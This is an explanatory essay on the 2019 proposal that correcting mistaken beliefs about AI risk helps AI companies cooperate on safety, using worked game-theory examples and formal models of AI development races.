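# Correcting mistaken beliefs about AI safety and security risks to help AI companies cooperate

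## The 2019 proposal and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release capable systems, and making those systems safe takes time and money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that these companies would cooperate more on safety if somebody corrected certain false beliefs, including the belief that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks. They worried more broadly that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than they would like. All three authors worked at OpenAI, one of the competing companies, which later released the chatbot ChatGPT.

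### Safety, security and cooperation

Askell and colleagues called an AI system safe if it reliably works as intended, and secure if it leaves little room for misuse or subversion. A safety risk is therefore the chance that a system causes harm because it does not work as intended, like a car whose brakes fail. A security risk is the chance that somebody attacks, steals, takes over or misuses the system. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that performs well in normal traffic but that a hacker can control remotely. The two kinds of risk overlap, since the hacker can then crash the car. Usage also varies. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The distinction is still useful for discussing developers' beliefs, because a developer can take accidents seriously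 and think little about theft, for example by testing a model for months while letting anyone on the staff copy its files.

In the 2019 paper, a company "cooperates" when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. That means testing systems before release and being willing to delay or abandon one that fails. The level is acceptable if most people would find the remaining risk tolerable and the evidence about that risk good enough. Cooperation comes in degrees, but the paper treats it as a yes-or-no matter to keep the analysis simple.

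US airlines cooperate in this sense. After two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, industry, labour and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. According to *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025), the group decided early on that airlines would share their safety data and not compete on safety. The airlines continued to compete on fares and routes. Ten years later the team reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation, according to ASIAS, the data-sharing programme that the industry and the federal regulator launched in 2007. The 83% figure doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation, because the regulator was also pressing for fewer accidents. ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. In October 2025, Higgins thought that AI companies still appeared to be working on safety individually.

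A company "defects" when it lets its investment in safety fall below the acceptable level in order to move faster. An airline that skipped inspections to get its planes back in the air sooner would be defecting. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of a company that releases an image-recognition model before its engineers have properly tested it in the real world, because it fears that a rival will release one first. Askell and colleagues added that a company can defect without meaning to, if it fails to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety.

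Companies that cooperate in this way agree to keep up their safety work, but they can still compete on most things, including product quality, price and hiring. Askell and colleagues were careful to preserve this competition because it usually serves the public. A price war, for example, hurts the companies but helps their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids rivals to fix prices. Competition that reduces safety is different because it harms customers and bystanders.

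The authors described such a contest as a collective action problem, meaning a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example from ice hockey in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He quoted a *Newsweek* report on why professionals played without helmets even after a stick had badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He thought that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

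Both beliefs and incentives influenced the hockey players' decisions about helmets. Many of them thought that a helmet would make them play worse. If that was false, the facts might have been enough to persuade them, but if it was true, each player needed a rule that bound his opponents too. The same report quoted another player, Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury and said he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said. Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew Awrey did not wear one. This is only one anecdote, but Awrey's behavior stayed the same even though he no longer underrated the danger.

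Askell and colleagues loosened the usual definition of a collective action problem. They started from Jon Elster's version, derived from Schelling, which requires that each party do better by defecting *regardless* of what the others do. Theirs requires only that each party expects to do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. This matters for their proposal because a company may be defecting only because it expects everyone else to, in which case news about its rivals' plans can change its choice. Elster's definition rules that out. They add in a footnote that some collective action problems arise because a party is mistaken about what cooperating and defecting are worth to it, and that correcting the mistake then removes the problem.

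### Why the authors expected too little investment

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators all push companies towards safe products. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that these outside pressures make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. They thought the same pressures were weaker in AI.

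Customers cannot judge how safe a complex machine-learning model is, much as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies their plane. Even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produces a given output. Buyers who cannot tell a safe system from a risky one will not pay more for the safe one, and waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if some failures are irreversible.

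Companies may also misjudge their own systems. A large model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so its failures are hard to predict. An overconfident company will spend too little on precautions or unintentionally release something harmful. This part of the argument depends most directly on false belief, but correcting that belief would be hard if, as the authors themselves held, nobody could yet measure the risks of a particular system well.

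Much of the harm from unsafe products falls on people who didn't buy them. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. The proposal's AI example is software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, where bias would harm the defendant rather than the purchaser. A company that neither loses sales nor pays damages over such harm has little financial reason to prevent it. Even liability law provides too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

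The first company to market, meanwhile, may lock in customers who find it costly to switch, and may secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its chance of being first rises and its rivals' chances fall, so they have a reason to make the same cut. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are riskier.

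The authors assumed for this argument that companies care only about profit. They called this a worst case and did not find it plausible. They also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

Their second caveat, which affects the whole argument, is that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some studies of other industries suggest that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues therefore said their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

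Later writers have taken both sides. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that first-mover dynamics are driving up spending on AI development while companies neglect research into possible catastrophes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which concerns rivalry between countries, argues that early leads in AI do not last because efficiency gains let competitors catch up with far fewer resources.

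The 2026 market is consistent with short-lived leads. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that leadership was changing hands every few months and that several business buyers were avoiding long commitments so they could switch suppliers. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI, by 34.4% to 32.3%, among businesses that use the expense-management company Ramp (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). Ramp's figures leave out a lot, and OpenAI objected that its large corporate customers do not pay by credit card. By August, Ramp's data showed OpenAI recovering (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026).

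OpenAI's head start did not protect it for long. That is some evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage, but it does not show that the pressure to hurry has gone. Askell and colleagues had allowed for a race without a finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead, and they expected the incentive to speed up to remain, especially where the gaps between companies are small. That incentive may even be stronger when customers can leave within a quarter.

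### The mistaken beliefs and the evidence for them

The paper names three misconceptions that stand in the way of cooperation:

- that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks;
- that what counts is gaining more than a rival, when a company should look at what it gains or loses in absolute terms;
- that the interests of the parties conflict more than they really do.

Here, a misconception is a belief that contradicts evidence available to the person who holds it. Two engineers who have read the same studies but disagree about the chance of a catastrophe have an open disagreement, and neither needs correcting. Askell and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they recommended correcting people who are "demonstrably uninformed". The item about relative gains fits this definition poorly, because wanting to beat a rival is a preference, and it may be a sensible one in a race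 that rewards companies by rank. It becomes a mistake only when a company misjudges how much it would gain from an outcome that is good for everyone.

Besides correcting errors, the authors wanted this first strategy to show developers that others share their concerns, and that the others know this too, since a company that wrongly thinks it is the only one worried has little reason to hold back. For the same reason, they advised against needlessly hostile talk about AI races, which can create the distrust it describes. Their three other strategies were to work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of AI development to outside oversight, and reward high safety standards and penalise low ones.

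Before the paper appeared, Conn (2017) had reported a rival explanation in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, quoted there, considered corner-cutting simply selfish, because a company puts the public at greater risk when it expects to get most of the benefits of racing. Such a company may already understand the danger, in which case telling it about the risks again would achieve nothing unless it was wrong about who would get the benefits.

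Askell and colleagues cited three earlier works on accidents and misuse to support the claim that some people wrongly ignore the risks. Those works describe what can go wrong with AI systems. They did not survey developers, and they don't show how many developers hold the mistaken belief or whether those who do have authority over decisions.

The paper's main example of successful communication is research on algorithmic bias. Researchers and activists had documented biases in systems that companies and public bodies were already using in criminal justice and online recommendations. The authors credited them with alerting a large and growing part of the AI community to the dangers of careless development. That is plausible, but the authors gave no figures for the change in awareness and did not ask whether any company then spent more on safety.

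Their other example is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that came out of a conference in California and has 5,720 signatures. Under the fifth, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Askell and colleagues think public commitments like this one help companies form stable expectations of one another. Signing required no sacrifice, however, and the principles include no way to check on the signatories. Elon Musk, who evidently shared the concern about safety, signed them. Conn quoted him in the same year saying that AI companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would crush any company that did not.

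The 2019 paper did not test whether a company changes its conduct once its beliefs improve. Its authors presented it as the beginning of a research programme, and it left most questions about this strategy open. These include whether a belief about risk can change a company's decision, and whether better information would slow a race or speed it up. Others are what developers believe about the risks and about what their rivals believe, which of those beliefs the evidence contradicts, and whether campaigns or conversations change them. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said that the risks required them to slow down, so they were not ignoring the risks. If their companies still cannot slow down together, a further question is whether the obstacle is some other false belief, perhaps about one another, or the incentives.

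## How a belief about risk enters the decision to cooperate

A company deciding how long to test a system before release needs to estimate how dangerous the system is and whether its rivals will be as careful. Askell and colleagues combined the two estimates in a table from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Two companies each cooperate or defect, and each letter in the table stands for the value a company expects from one combination of their choices.

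| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **Company defects** | *c* | *d* |

The company's belief about risk affects its expected values because it weighs each possible outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. If it thinks that skipping tests brings a one-in-ten chance of a disaster, it subtracts a tenth of its loss from such a disaster from its payoff in each box where somebody skips them. The company acts on its own estimate, so a mistaken estimate influences its decision as much as an accurate one would.

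### The trust threshold

Let *p* be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperation pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is the expected value of cooperating and the right side is the expected value of defecting. Rearranging gives

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*)

Here *a* − *c* is what the company gains by being careful when its rival is careful too, and *d* − *b* is what it gives up by being careful when its rival is not. If both differences are positive, cooperation pays when

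*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

The fraction on the right is the company's trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival cooperating at which cooperating is also in the company's interest. Askell and colleagues use the term but don't write out the fraction. A company with a threshold of 20% can have reason to cooperate even if it thinks its rival probably won't, while one with a threshold of 90% needs to be nearly sure that its rival will.

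The fraction is valid only when *a* exceeds *c* and *d* exceeds *b*. If *c* exceeds *a* and *d* exceeds *b*, defecting is better whatever the rival does, and no amount of trust will make cooperating the better choice. If *a* exceeds *c* and *b* exceeds *d*, cooperating is better even when the rival is careless.

Askell and colleagues drew five factors from the inequality, each of which makes cooperation more attractive:

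- **High trust** (*p* is high): the company is confident that its rival will cooperate.
- **Shared upside** (*a* is high): both do well if both are careful.
- **Low exposure** (*b* is high): a company loses little by being the only careful one, for example because customers will pay extra for a safe product.
- **Low advantage** (*c* is low): a company gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful, for example because a regulator would fine it.
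- **Shared downside** (*d* is low): both do badly if neither is careful.

A footnote in the paper reverses the directions for *b* and *c*, but the main text has them right.

The factors also affect one another. If a new fine makes defecting less attractive to a company's rival, the company has more reason to trust that rival, and the rival may trust it in return. Distrust can build up in the same way. Close competition discourages cooperation because it raises what a company could gain by defecting, which also gives its rival less reason to trust it.

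A stronger belief in the risk lowers *c* and *d*, which favours cooperation. It also lowers *b*, which works against cooperation, because a careful company can still suffer from a disaster its rival causes. The net effect depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two AI companies each earn 50 if they both cooperate or both defect. If only one defects, it gets ahead and earns 80, while its rival earns 20. A disaster costs each company 200, whoever causes it. Each company believes that the chance of a disaster is zero if both cooperate, *r* if one defects and 1.5*r* if both do. The four values are then *a* = 50, *b* = 20 − 200*r*, *c* = 80 − 200*r* and *d* = 50 − 300*r*.

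| Believed risk *r* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 | Defecting |
| 0.10 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 20 | Defecting |
| 0.20 | 50 | −20 | 40 | −10 | Cooperating, if *p* is above 50% |
| 0.25 | 50 | −30 | 30 | −25 | Cooperating, if *p* is above 20% |
| 0.35 | 50 | −50 | 10 | −55 | Cooperating, whatever the rival does |

When *r* is 0, both companies defect and each earns 50, the same as if both had cooperated. They therefore see no collective action problem and would see nothing to gain from an appeal to work together on safety.

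At 0.10 the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each gets 50 if both are careful and 20 if both are careless. But a company whose rival is careful can get 60 by defecting, and one whose rival is careless gets 20 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

At 0.20 the game becomes a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone goes hungry. Similarly, each company wants to cooperate if its rival cooperates and to defect if its rival defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone.

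The changes occur at *r* = 0.15, where the prisoner's dilemma ends, and at *r* = 0.30, above which cooperating is always the better choice. Between these values, the trust threshold is 0.3/*r* − 1, which falls from 100% to zero as *r* rises.

Correcting a company's belief about risk may therefore not change its decision. A company that raises its estimate of the risk from zero to 0.10 has learned something important about its product, but it still defects. A later increase from 0.20 to 0.25, though half as large, reduces the trust needed for cooperation from 50% to 20%.

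Correcting a mistaken belief can also reduce cooperation. If the best estimate of the risk is 0.10, a company that cooperates because it believes the risk is 0.25 is overestimating it, and correcting that belief would give the company a reason to stop. The proposal to correct beliefs therefore relies on companies underestimating the risk and on the true risk being high enough to give them a reason to cooperate.

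Beliefs about security can also affect the table. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about a race between states to build superintelligent AI, Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival could close much of a technological gap cheaply by stealing the leader's research. In the invented example, a lone defector's 80 depends on its lead. Suppose it has also neglected security and sees an even chance of a theft that would put both companies level at 50. It then expects 65 before allowing for accidents and, with *r* at 0.10, 45 after allowing for them, which is less than the 50 from cooperating. A company that realises it might lose its lead can therefore leave the prisoner's dilemma without becoming more worried about accidents.

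### How much danger it takes to leave the prisoner's dilemma

Several recent models suggest that whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as commentators often describe it, depends on how dangerous the competitors think the race is. Most of these models are about states, which have different aims and powers from companies, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both proceed at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore gives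 a country an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but if either country accelerates, both incur a loss from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds that loss and a coordination game if it is smaller.

With these payoffs, the trust threshold is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost. If a country thinks the cost is twice the gain, it needs to be 50% sure that its rival will cooperate, and if it thinks the cost is ten times the gain, it needs to be only 10% sure. Katzke and Futerman similarly argued, without giving a formula, that a state needs less confidence as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, so an agreement could work even if the parties could only verify it imperfectly.

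*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how likely disaster must seem before the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If losing control of the resulting AI is nine times as bad as winning the race is good, the change happens once the believed chance of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. In this model, the point of change doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to somebody else, but fear of losing still matters because it raises the trust threshold after the change.

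These results depend on values as well as facts. One commenter on the post objected that an individual leader might weigh the outcomes quite differently, since superintelligent AI could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Two leaders who agree on a 5% chance of disaster could then face different payoffs, and so be playing different games. Neither would be mistaken about the risk, so hearing the 5% figure again would not change what either does.

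*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the level of danger at which a state would pause if its rival paused from the level at which it would pause even if its rival kept racing. These levels correspond to the turning points at 0.15 and 0.30 in the invented example. The paper's model fixes the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that each state will pause alongside its rival once it thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause alone only once it thinks a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two levels, both states would like to stop, but neither will without some assurance that the other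 will stop too.

When the states are unequal, the model also allows the leader to pause while the state behind it races to catch up, even though the leader cannot rely on that state to pause too.

A company's estimate of how much its own care reduces the risk can matter as much as its estimate of the risk itself. In the invented example, the risk rises by half when a second company becomes careless. Suppose instead that one careless company causes all the danger, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. A company that stays careful beside a careless rival then prevents nothing. At *r* = 0.25, its trust threshold is 60% instead of 20%, and being careful alone is not worthwhile at any level of risk. A company may sincerely believe that its care prevents nothing beside a careless rival, which is different from believing that the risk is small.

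If a second careless company adds a great deal of risk, more trust can make a company less likely to cooperate. Suppose the risk triples when both defect and *r* is 0.10, so that *a* is 50, *b* is 0, *c* is 60 and *d* is −10. Each company now does best by doing the opposite of its rival, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Cooperating is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is *less* than 50% likely to cooperate. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their footnotes. Abraham and colleagues considered chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their main model assumes the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They list changing that assumption as future work.

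### When one company is mistaken

So far both companies have held the same belief about the risk. Now suppose one is confident that *r* is 0, while the other is worried and puts it at 0.25. The confident company defects because it expects 80 instead of 50 if its rival is careful, and 50 instead of 20 if its rival is careless. The worried company predicts this and expects −30 if it stays careful and −25 if it defects, so it defects too.

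One company's misconception has stopped the other, more worried company from acting cautiously. By its own estimate, the worried company can expect a payoff of −25 when it could have had 50, though an observer who saw only the two companies' conduct could easily conclude that both were ignoring the danger. The belief that needs correcting is the rival's, because telling the worried company more about the danger would not help unless its estimate of the risk rose above 0.30.

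Askell and colleagues describe the same chain of events in words. A less cautious company expects to lose less by taking advantage of a cautious one. The cautious company therefore becomes less confident that its rival will be as careful, and also expects more harm if that rival gets ahead.

An actor can fully accept the danger and still race because it fears that a rival will build the system if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligent AI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build such a system if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned above all with its own survival would go ahead. If it became sure that China would not build the system, it would stop for the same reason.

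At least one company has openly made part of its caution depend on its rivals. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable AI models) released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Under these conditions, a careless rival could still lead OpenAI to relax a requirement, even if its view of the underlying danger had not changed.

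The worried company needs an accurate second-order belief, meaning a belief about what somebody else believes. Suppose the confident company reads the evidence and raises its estimate to 0.25, but the worried company doesn't hear of this. The worried company still expects its rival to defect, so it defects first.

This qualifies the paper's footnote about collective action problems that can be solved just by correcting mistaken beliefs. If the confident company's estimate of the risk rises from 0 to 0.10, it still defects. If it rises to 0.25, both companies are in a stag hunt, where cooperation is possible but mutual defection remains stable. To cooperate, each must also think the other is at least 20% likely to do so. Correcting the belief about risk is enough by itself only if it raises a company's estimate above 0.30. Below that, companies also need some information about one another.

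Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks in the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to later research. Roussel and colleagues likewise assume equal beliefs about how much harm a catastrophe would do, and leave unequal beliefs to later research. For now, the analysis of a single mistaken company therefore relies on the reasoning above and on race models with hidden information, which study related problems.

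### Where the two-company table falls short

A company counts only the harm it expects to bear itself, unless it cares about the public for the public's sake. In the invented example, the company's loss of 200 might be part of a disaster that does 5,000 of harm to everyone else, which the company would otherwise leave out of its calculation. If bankruptcy caps the company's own loss at 100, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until *r* reaches 0.30, twice the earlier level. A company that correctly believes the risk is 0.25 would then defect against even the most trustworthy rival. Better information about the danger to the public cannot change this result, but making the company pay for more of the harm could.

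Treating care as all or nothing probably exaggerates how suddenly behaviour changes, since a company that becomes slightly more worried can add a week of testing or hire three more security engineers. Roussel and colleagues defend a yes-or-no choice as closer to how governments decide, but suggest that a state might sometimes do best with a middle option, continuing development with more attention to safety. A small correction could therefore have a small effect in practice, even where the invented example shows none.

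A company can also misread what its rival is doing. Askell and colleagues assumed that each company perfectly understands the other's actions, but noted that a real agreement to develop AI responsibly may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept it. The trust threshold is less useful to a company that cannot tell whether its rival cooperated last time.

Companies that interact repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because a rival can reward care and retaliate against carelessness. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with *r* = 0.10, a company that defects against a careful rival gets 60 instead of 50, a one-time gain of 10. If the rival then defects in every later round, the company gets 20 instead of 50 each time, a loss of 30 per round. Cooperation can therefore last if, after each round, there is more than a 25% chance of another. Askell and colleagues concluded that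 one-shot games are more likely to understate the prospects for cooperation than to overstate them.

Repetition also means that a small correction that doesn't change a company's choice in a single round could change its conduct over many rounds. A company that believes the risk is 0 expects 50 from mutual defection, the same as from mutual cooperation, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it. Once it believes the risk is 0.10, it expects less from mutual defection, so the threat gives it some reason to cooperate.

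But future rounds encourage cooperation only if companies expect them to happen. If both companies know which round is the last, each will defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues argue that AGI would end the game, though nobody knows in which round it will arrive. In their model, when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the returns that countries earn before it arrives matter more, which helps cooperation if careful development earns better returns. Askell and colleagues similarly thought that very fast progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. A belief that AGI is near can therefore weaken cooperation even among companies that agree about the danger.

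In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a repeated race and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if that player won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

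In a planned comparison, players facing a maximum risk of 60% and those facing 90% did not differ significantly in how often they chose unsafe development. Their opponent's behaviour mattered more. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so or when they were falling behind.

This result fits the view that a competitor responds to its rival at least as much as to the danger. But it is weak evidence about companies, because the players were individuals in a short game, the researchers told them the risk outright, and one player's unsafe choices did not endanger the other. A sharp threshold could also explain the result if 60% and 90% were on the same side of it.

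That explanation conflicts with the researchers' own model of players who respond strongly to payoffs. In that model, the most successful strategy starts unsafely at 60% and safely at 90%, then responds to the opponent's last move in both cases. The real players' choices fitted a version of the model in which players respond weakly to payoffs and their choices vary a lot at random. If managers are equally erratic, a company may defect even after crossing its trust threshold, or sometimes cooperate without having crossed it.

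## What models of AI races say about better information

If an AI company published tests showing that its newest system can carry out a cyberattack without human help, its rivals would learn both that such systems are more dangerous than they thought and how far ahead the company is. These two kinds of information can affect a race in opposite ways. The proposal to correct mistaken beliefs is about the danger, while the best-known theoretical result on information in AI races is about rivals' positions.

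### Knowing how far ahead rivals are

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an early formal model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams, which could belong to companies or states, race to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
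3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's safety level alone fixes the chance of disaster, which is 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, for enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

A large *μ* means differences in skill matter more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what it expects the others to choose. The result depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

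If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. In all three cases, a team takes complete precautions if the formula gives a value above 1.

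The last formula comes from the second team's temptation to overtake. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader cannot safely go above that level. Averaging over all possible leads gives the chance of disaster under full information, when *μ* is at least as large as *e*:

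1 − (*μ*ⁿ⁺¹ − (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((*n* + 1)*eμ*ⁿ)

With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, this is 1 − (8 − 1)/12, or about 42%. The table compares this case with one where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
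| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing positions in the race raises the danger mainly because teams can tell when the race is close. If two teams know they are nearly equal, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, which pushes both towards taking no precautions. Teams that don't know their positions can't tell when a small cut in precautions would be decisive. A team that knows it has a large lead can be careful, but this benefit is limited because it can't take more than complete precautions.

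The paper concludes that danger increases as teams learn more about capabilities. In the right-hand column, however, the chance of disaster falls from 78% when teams know only their own capabilities to 67% when they also know their rivals'. In both columns, teams are still safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own.

The three cases differ only in what teams know about capabilities. In all of them, every team already knows exactly how its safety level affects the chance of disaster, so this result is not an argument against telling developers about risks.

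*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how incomplete information about states' differing capabilities affects their investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues, who also model states, cite it to support the claims that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level and that a joint pause is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states will pause together once a catastrophe seems about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Making the winner's advantage 30% smaller lowers that threshold to about 0.8 times.

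Their formulas also show how a known lead changes each side's choice. Suppose both states know that one is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning if both pause or both race. The leader will now join a pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the state behind will join only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad. Revealing the gap therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the other state less willing.

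Better knowledge of the technology can also encourage racing. Roussel and colleagues include a measure of uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and what it would take. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the figure for pausing together from 1.6 to about 0.8 and the figure for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2. A state that is less sure its extra speed will win the race has less reason to accept the danger. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about the size of a rival's lead to help in the same way but have not yet modelled it.

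### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what its rivals do, so information about them only helps it decide how much safety to give up. In a longer race, companies can use the same kind of information to notice when a rival cuts safety and respond, which discourages them all from cutting it.

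*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change how fast they advance at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability grows. In this model, pacing means both companies advance only as fast as safety research.

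Whether pacing can last depends on what the paper calls the effective hazard, which summarises how quickly racing would bring disaster. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, in which safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. (A constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within one period.)

- Below 0.5, two companies that are level with safety research cannot keep pacing, because either would gain by racing.
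- Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 1, pacing is still stable but permanent racing is not.

In one example from the middle range, with a hazard of 0.9, a company with a small lead faces a rival that races whatever happens. The company's expected payoff is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down alone for a while. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

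Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company can hide a new system until release. A company could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. If we apply their condition to the same illustrative numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.6, companies can sustain pacing only if systems stay hidden for no more than about 0.09 periods. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.61 periods, and at 1 or above there is no limit.

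In this model, learning about a rival's progress can make the race safer. The paper suggests that companies could gain from revealing their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access). In the calculation, the two kinds of information can also partly substitute for each other, so companies that agree the danger is high can cooperate with less knowledge of what their rivals are doing.

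*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models two companies, but a company that stops cannot start again. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends by a certain point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the gains from continuing. A company considering whether to stop knows that its rival will notice and will then have reason to stop too. If the news travels too slowly, both companies may race until disaster. With the paper's example numbers, this becomes possible when the news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average.

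The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose each company sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes somewhat more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, two rational companies can still stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the race ends in disaster. If news arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end cooperation, even though a larger one would support it.

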